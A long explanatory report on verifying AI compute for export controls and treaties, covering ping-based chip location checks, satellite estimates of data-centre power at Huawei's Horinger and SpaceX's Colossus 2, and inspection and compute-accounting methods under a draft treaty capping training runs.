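A fast answer proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a bad connection. Cables take detours, routers delay data when traffic is heavy, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the upper bound on the chip's distance.

A signal takes 3 milliseconds to travel from the landmark to a chip 300 km away and back. If the network and the signature add another 27, the measured time is 30 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes much of southern China, so the chip fails the check even though it is exactly where its owner said it would be.

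To reduce such errors, the landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the shortest delay, because congestion varies and can only add to the delay. Operators can also put landmarks close to the big data centres. Neither method helps with a chip that doesn't respond, which may be in a warehouse, switched off, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that delay checks give little visibility during shipping and storage, before anyone has installed the chips. This gap matters because smugglers typically divert chips in transit.

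A small error rate can produce a lot of work. If a million registered chips were abroad and 1 per cent of the lawful ones failed the location check, BIS would have about 10,000 alerts to sort through. The alerts would come in groups, because a network fault affects a whole data centre at once, and one visit could clear thousands of chips. But a large diversion would look roughly the same, with all the chips in a data centre ceasing to respond at once.

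### Why not GPS?

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips in data centres because its signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer explains. A GPS receiver also works out its own position and then reports it, so the regulator has to trust the report. In a ping check, the landmark itself measures how long the chip takes to reply.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation, accepted the imprecision of delay-based checks. They are much less precise than GPS, but they are harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. The imprecision also benefits customers, who may not want an American company to know exactly which building their chips are in.

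### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It came out in September 2026, while Congress was considering the bill.

They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, someone other than the chip's holder must be able to confirm the result, the result must locate the chip closely enough and be hard to falsify, and the check must be repeatable as chips move. They applied these criteria to physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and electronic geolocation, which includes GPS, ping checks, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

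Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar warns, for example, that an operator can stage a video tour or generate one with AI.

CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, ping checks and physical inspections. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. This is mostly because checking another thousand chips costs very little once the landmarks are running, whereas an inspector has to travel to the chips.

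This ranking does not settle whether either method is worth buying, and CSET is cautious on that question. It calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and expects verification to help by producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise added that the extra cost might make some smugglers give up, but that exactly how many is unknowable. He also thinks smuggling cannot be prevented completely, and sees the aim as disrupting the large rings.

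CSET prefers a central ping system, with a small number of physical inspections to follow up its leads. A single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would know where each chip should be and check that it was there, even after the chip had changed hands several times. The alternative, making each owner report on the chips it holds, works badly when the owner is a smuggler. CSET would also have an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest in reporting that they are not where they should be.

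CSET would first let companies choose their own methods for a testing period, after which BIS could make the best ones compulsory. The bill's open list of options fits that testing period quite well, but CSET's four criteria would exclude a bare attestation.

### A million dollars, or rather more

IAPS had concluded in 2024 that a software-only system was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Supporters of the bill have good reason to like this number, but it looks too low for a worldwide system. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each:

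100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

The servers alone would therefore cost more in one year than the first estimate allowed for several years. Transformer suggests that renting ordinary servers could save money, since a demonstration on H100s used ones rented from Google. But neither figure includes the cost of sending inspectors to look at chips that fail the location check, and CSET's design depends on those inspections.

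Even the higher figure is small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case alone. Staff may be the scarcer resource, and a cheap system for generating alerts is of little use if nobody has time to follow them up. Avellar reports that BIS is struggling to carry out its existing checks, and that the $450 million the administration has requested for it for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

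### Weaknesses in the method

CSET favours location verification in its study, but says that the method has significant shortcomings that limit its net value, and that these have received too little attention.

The signature in step 3 proves that a reply came from a particular chip only as long as the chip's key stays secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip, such as a smuggler, could extract the key. They propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

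The software is another weak point. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that measures built only in software or firmware are easier to defeat than tamper-proof hardware, which would take considerable further research. It argues that large data centres would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips at once. That difficulty would do little to stop small dealers, but a few very large schemes account for most of the known smuggling.

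Critics also worry that the system could harm honest chip owners. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that any tracking system would itself become a target for hackers and could reveal sensitive sites. He expects lawful companies to bear the costs and deal with false alarms while smugglers adapt. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies already collect far more revealing data, such as each chip's power use and temperature. That is a fair answer on privacy but a less convincing one on security, because a new channel into a data centre needs protecting however little data it carries.

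### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it had joined other trade groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full technical review before any legislation.

Foster gave a different account in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. On its own, this account is only Foster's recollection, and he is a sponsor of the bill.

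Nvidia's products support him, however. In December 2025 The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software was an optional update that used security features already in the chips. According to The American Bazaar, it estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and was about as precise as other internet services. Nvidia announced the tool that month under the name Fleet Intelligence, presenting it mainly as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance.

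On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer from outside the company, who will report to Huang and the board, and creating a vice-president post to oversee intelligence and national security work.

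After that announcement, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. The industry's stronger objection is that they are untested, and CSET concedes this by proposing a testing period. A tool that works for a cooperative customer with a good network connection may do worse when the owner wants to fake the chip's location.

Nvidia's scheme also differs from CSET's design. Nvidia both supplies the tool and sells the chips, a conflict of interest CSET wanted to avoid. The requirement covers neoclouds, a category that fits Megaspeed well, but the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went through a front company and brokers.

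Nvidia's remaining objection is about trust. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips, the company said they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Foreign customers may distrust a ping check too, even though it is neither. If they see American chips as tracking devices, some may prefer Huawei's, though Transformer judged those far behind in quality and scale.

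### Location, user and use

Avellar separates three things that an export control may need to verify: where the chip is, who is using it, and what for. Each needs its own evidence. Exporters can identify users by searching company records for hidden owners, which works before a sale but does not monitor the buyer afterwards. They can check the use by comparing what a customer declares with its actual business. Both methods give much weaker evidence than locating a chip by timing signals in milliseconds.

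Hoefer gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. Its location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A working ping system might have helped to find the chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory, or at least shown when they stopped responding. But the chips that Megaspeed kept in Southeast Asia and rented to Chinese companies would have passed every location check.

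## Estimating a data centre's computing power from outside: Horinger and Colossus 2

Location checks on American chips would not help with Huawei's Ascend chips, which Huawei sells inside China without an American licence. Outsiders must gauge the compute in a building full of them from satellite images, published documents and estimates of how many chips Huawei could have put there.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, which they describe as the largest AI data centre in the world.

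### What an outsider can see

AI chips produce so much heat that most modern AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centres, treats this equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation as signs of a data centre. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Substations can be hard to spot in China and the Gulf, where they are often indoors.

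Free images with ten-metre pixels are enough to follow the early stages of construction, such as land clearing. Analysts buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. They can also check a company's statements against such images. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

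Permits add details that images lack. In the United States, backup diesel generators and gas turbines usually need air-quality permits, which can give their number and capacity. Images can also be used to check the permits. At the first Colossus site, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. Many countries publish fewer such documents, so outsiders have less of this evidence in the places where they might need it most.

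Water vapour over the cooling towers is also a sign that a site is running, as are the coloured ghosts that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's 3.5-metre-resolution thermal images show when a site's cooling starts up. Satellite Vu sells these images, so its claim needs an independent test.

### Horinger: from cooling towers to chips

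The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the North zone, which has far fewer cooling towers, leaving four buildings with dense cooling.

Epoch AI's cooling model converts the visible equipment into electrical power. It relates a unit's cooling capacity to features such as its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. The next step is

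IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

*IT power* is the electricity that servers and network equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The model gives 286 megawatts for the four buildings.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, reduces this to 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone:

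286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

One of the four buildings had not started up by November 2026, which leaves 170 megawatts in operation. The occupancy rate is for the whole zone, not for Huawei's buildings specifically. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three running buildings, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents, which is still within the published interval.

No image shows which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. On that assumption, the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing speed of an H100, so the 910Cs alone provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye checked their estimate against Huawei's sales. The site would have used about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026,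 which is plausible for one of China's largest data centres.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that compute policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts could hardly determine chip numbers, chip types or power use from satellite images. Judging by Horinger, they seem to have been right about chip types but too pessimistic about power.

### Colossus 2: from a company filing to cooling towers

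For Colossus 2 the calculation runs in the opposite direction, because SpaceX has disclosed its chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes them from SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document that an American company submits before it sells shares to the public. The filing lists two clusters of about 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Each one is worth about 2.5 H100s:

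440,000 × 2.5 = 1.1 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's exact figure is 1,112,000. From the chips, it puts the site's IT power at 946 megawatts. To confirm that the expansion was in place by June 2026, it looked at the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 megawatts, and the gas turbines, which could supply about 900 megawatts. Both are within about 10 per cent of the estimate from the chips.

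A securities filing deserves more trust than a social media post because investors can sue over false statements in it. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that when Musk announced Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, an image from Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling.

The comparison with Horinger can now be split into two parts. Colossus 2 has about 5.6 times as much IT power, and each of its megawatts supports about 2.5 times as much compute:

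5.6 × 2.5 = 14

Horinger has an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. The difference in electricity supply accounts for more of this gap than the difference in chip efficiency, but an analyst who compared the sites by electricity alone would put Horinger at 18 per cent. Uncertainty about Horinger widens the 7 per cent estimate to a range of about 3 to 13 per cent, and Colossus 2 is far ahead even at the top of that range.

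Horinger and Colossus 2 are single sites, so comparing them does not show how China and the United States compare overall. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, which their firm sells, is over 24 gigawatts in China, compared with 56 in the United States. These totals cover data centres of every kind, not only those used for AI.

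### The published error

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, estimated at 286 megawatts, that gives a range of about 204 to 400 megawatts. The range for compute is wider because it also includes uncertainty about the chips.

Judging by product specifications, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, but its results have been between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as an estimate from a known number of chips. In two cases Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity, and its estimate was very close. One was a Google building in Omaha, where the model estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers and the water flow in a permit implied almost the same capacity.

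These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI adjusted it partly to fit the reference cases. A new site with unfamiliar equipment could produce a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and came up with an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

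Epoch AI can also miss whole sites. It estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with an interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage was about 15 per cent at launch in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

Suppose an outsider knows only that a data centre can draw one gigawatt. A first estimate of its compute needs two assumptions. The whole site uses 1.2 times as much power as its IT equipment, which is Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies (it uses 1.4 for others). Each H100-class chip takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The number of chips is then

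1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 600,000

If they run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second, they do

600,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 700 times the example run of 2.7 × 10^24. But the chips may not be H100s, and 40 per cent is only a typical utilisation. The table repeats the calculation using the power per H100-equivalent at three real sites. The third site is covered in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which estimates that Google's own chips there provide 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts.

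| Chips as at | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 1 GW | 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 20% | at 40% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 2.1 kW | 400,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| First estimate (H100) | 1.4 kW | 600,000 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Google Omaha | 1.2 kW | 700,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 980,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

A gigawatt can therefore correspond to between 0.6 and 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Training on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest runs now use, would roughly double the top figure and widen the range to about twelvefold. Ranking sites by power can also give a different order from ranking them by compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's site at New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts, although Colossus 2 has more compute.

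*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposed measuring the energy that reaches a data centre and converting it into FLOP. This would correct for idle time, which matters because average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI. But it would not reveal the chip type, and it would require access to a meter, which an outsider working from satellite images doesn't have.

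How much the uncertainty matters depends on the limit a monitor is checking. At 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four days, or in two to eight days across Epoch AI's interval, so the existing estimate is enough to show that the site could cross it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Horinger would need between seven months and more than two years to reach the highest of these caps, and a monitor checking it would have good reason to want a narrower interval.

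### An ordinary cloud site

A standard Amazon Web Services data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Its analysts can still recognise them, and found a site in Mississippi by comparing the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they knew in Indiana. But the outside of a building doesn't show how much of the equipment inside is AI chips and how much is ordinary servers for websites and databases.

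Few cooling towers usually mean few AI chips, but the Amazon buildings are an exception, which is also a reason for some caution about Horinger's North zone. Epoch AI expects such exceptions to become rarer as chips use more power in less space.

### A site that a state conceals

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. Their evidence is a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A smaller site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

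Deliberate concealment is harder to assess. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site with 10,000 could do 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and one with 100,000 could do 3 × 10^26, both above the European threshold.

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might generate the power secretly. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), underwater sites of this size are technically feasible, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Data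 centres in mines and excavated caverns are much easier to maintain, and a state can pass off their construction as mining or civil engineering. Satellites are most likely to detect a hidden site during construction, especially an underwater one, which is very hard to detect once it is finished.

A developer could also hide chips behind the electricity meter of a large factory. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP within two years under generous assumptions. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 40,000. The 20,000 chips would draw about 32 megawatts, and Parshall assumes that a factory must use at least five times as much to mask them. Only about fifty American industrial sites use that much, among them refineries, steel mills and chip factories. If inspectors knew that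 one of fifty sites was hiding the chips, they would need to visit 48 to have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding them, which is manageable.

Detection takes more work if the developer spreads its computing over many small sites. Parshall's smallest example has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Such a site is easy to find if it has its own electricity meter, because its load stays constantly high day and night. It cannot be detected directly behind a larger business's meter, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of the businesses that might host one. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about as many visits as the American workplace safety agency makes in a year, roughly 30,000.

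Grid data could help a government find a private developer in its own country, or help an inspectorate that the host country supports. They are much less useful against a state that hides its own facility, because that state also controls the utility records.

This leaves a large role for intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart list spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to find a secret project, and rate them as highly feasible within a year. A big site offers more such leads because it employs more people and needs more deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what agencies could find by combining all these methods, so they give the sizes of sites that might escape detection rather than a probability of finding them. Sales records also put a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced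 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

### Training or inference?

A data centre that only answers users' questions can have the same chips, cooling and substation as one that trains models. Huawei's documentation describes the servers at Horinger as suitable for both uses. Colossus 2 has at least three users, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, and a satellite image does not show how they divide the chips. Contracts might show this, but Epoch AI notes that companies often keep such arrangements secret.

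Changes in a site's power use over time are more informative than its total use. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who distinguished training from inference by the timing of changes in power draw at a facility's meter. Parshall also reports that the same is possible further up the grid. Ansari's doubts about power data concerned a different comparison, between training and other heavy computing. The timing method requires frequent measurements from a utility or from sensors at the site, so it depends on cooperation that satellite observation does not require.

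Without that cooperation, outside evidence sets an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. Horinger could do about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, if we take the top of Epoch AI's interval and assume that every chip runs at full speed on 16-bit numbers. The vapour over its cooling towers would look the same whether Huawei was training a model or running a chatbot.

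## Inspecting data centres under a treaty that caps training runs

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips, trace the cables and read the power meters, which is impossible from satellite images. Under a treaty that caps training runs, the inspector must also find out what the chips have been computing, and a government may be helping the operator hide it.

This section uses as its test case a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI would most likely kill everyone if built under present conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The paper acknowledges that the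 political will for this does not exist, but the draft is useful for thinking about verification because it gives exact numbers.

### Thresholds and the chip register

The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
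| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The cap would ban both the example run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24. It is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, above which a developer only takes on extra duties. Among the other proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), one would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25, while another would reserve training above 10^24.

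Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation. Under the cap, an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, so a developer can't double its allowance by switching to the shorter format.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction, so an operator could not report working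 chips as broken and keep using them.

The limit of 16 follows from the FLOP thresholds. At half of full speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with an unregistered cluster could therefore do a small run without permission, but could not break the cap quickly.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over all its training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either country could refuse permission.

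### Four ways to cheat

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. Each half contains two ways to cheat:

- An operator declares a job that its chips did not actually do.
- An operator truthfully declares a job that breaks the rules, and hopes that nobody notices.
- An operator runs an undeclared job in a declared data centre.
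- An operator runs it in an undeclared data centre.

If inspectors can rule out all four, every large use of AI chips complies with the treaty. A rational cheat will choose whichever way is hardest to detect, so the system is about as good as its weakest check. A cheat could also split an illegal run evenly between a declared data centre and a hidden one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

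Baker and colleagues considered violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors under the draft treaty would have to detect smaller and shorter runs, because 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Methods good enough for the larger violations could therefore miss a run that breaks the cap.

The draft allows *challenge inspections* of suspected hidden sites, in which the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. But the treaty's Executive Council must agree by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious.

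The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless the council changes the limit. In Parshall's example, where 20,000 chips are hidden at one of fifty large industrial sites, inspectors would need 48 visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding them. That would take more than two years at 20 visits a year. Inspectors would first need good intelligence to shorten the list of sites.

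### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. They intend each layer to cover all four kinds of cheating, so that if one fails, the others can serve as backups.

| Layer | Evidence | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records of the code and data a chip has run | Security features on some AI chips | Protection against a state that has the chips in its hands |
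| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Some components | A way to work out from the data which program ran |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | Ordinary electricity meters | A reliable way to convert measurements into operations |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Reward and protection schemes in other fields | Evidence that they work against a state that selects loyal staff |
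| Interviews | Contradictions and slips in what staff say | Long practice in arms control | A reliable way to recognise a rehearsed lie |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | Existing agencies | Findings that other countries can check |

The on-chip layer depends on two features. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then record every job. *Confidential Computing* lets several parties feed encrypted data to a program they have all examined, and the hardware signs the result without showing anyone the data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined to test AI models confidentially.

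A pilot among willing partners provides little evidence of whether chip security would hold against a government that wants to break into its own chips. Researchers have repeatedly defeated hardware security features, and in one case a graduate student did it on a laptop. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

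Chips could also be built to run only with a current licence. This would make hidden data centres useless, but whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's computing. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger.

Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But a tap on the links between individual chips would have to handle about a terabyte a second, and the hardware for those links is often proprietary. Links between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second, which makes them easier to tap, but their traffic shows less of what the chips are doing. Traffic from either kind of link would fill an ordinary disk within seconds, so the taps would have to take random samples.

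The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. A large model takes many people to build. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors. To protect informants from surveillance, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who has reported something. Financial rewards may also help. The American securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

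A government could respond by giving the secret work to a few carefully chosen people and watching them closely. It would also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three layers would be, and expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. A treaty that came into force soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, informants and spies.

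### When a tenth of the computation is missing

Inspectors use compute accounting to look for undeclared jobs in declared data centres. They subtract the computation used by the jobs they have confirmed from the site's total, then check whether enough is left over for a violation.

A site with 10,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Suppose the inspectors confirm jobs that account for 90 per cent of this. The unexplained tenth is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the cap and enough for the whole example run. To rule out a violation, they would have to account for almost 97 per cent. The larger the site, the smaller the share that may go unexplained:

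| H100s at the site | FLOP in 90 days | Share that equals the 10^24 cap | Share that equals the 10^23 limit on further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Inspectors also have to keep a running total of unaccounted-for computing across quarters, because a developer can pause a training run and continue it later. If 3 per cent of the computing at the 10,000-chip site is unaccounted for in each of two consecutive quarters, each quarter's amount is below the cap, but together they exceed it, at 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

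The total amount of computation a site has done is hard to establish. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, and that there is no simple way to measure it. They describe three ways of dealing with this.

Inspectors can count the hours for which the chips were active and assume that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently. This method can miss undeclared work if the operator is more efficient than they think. Suppose they believe 40 per cent efficiency is the best anyone can achieve on these jobs, and the operator has secretly reached 44. It finishes 90 days' worth of declared work in about 82 days. In the other eight days the 10,000 chips can do 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work, and the total active hours will still match the declared jobs.

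Inspectors can also measure electricity use and estimate the number of operations from it. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, the traffic to and from memory, the cooling and the wear on the chip. Meta found that the speed of one of its training runs varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. At the 10,000-chip site, 2 per cent is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the cap but six times the limit on further training. Training programs often repeat calculations because that is quicker than fetching stored results. An operator could exaggerate how much calculation its declared jobs repeat and use the difference for something else.

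Finally, inspectors can compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the one expected from the declared job. This might expose the operator with the secret efficiency gain, because a changed program could produce a different pattern. But nobody has established how easily an operator could imitate the expected pattern while using fewer chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements in which significant errors are acceptable. A higher cap would be much easier to verify. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors could leave almost a third of the computation at the 10,000-chip site unexplained before that share was large enough for a violation. But it would also allow the models that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

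### Re-running samples of a training run

Accounting for chip time works only if the declared jobs are real, because an operator could invent a harmless training run to explain time spent on a forbidden one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of catching this by repeating parts of the run. Under its proposal, software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep enough records to prove which training run produced it. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large stock of untracked chips.

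In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the check works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights as *checkpoints* and keeps the code and data.
2. The inspectors pick some pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
3. On computers that both sides trust, they load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training up to the later one.
4. They compare the weights they get with the ones the developer saved.

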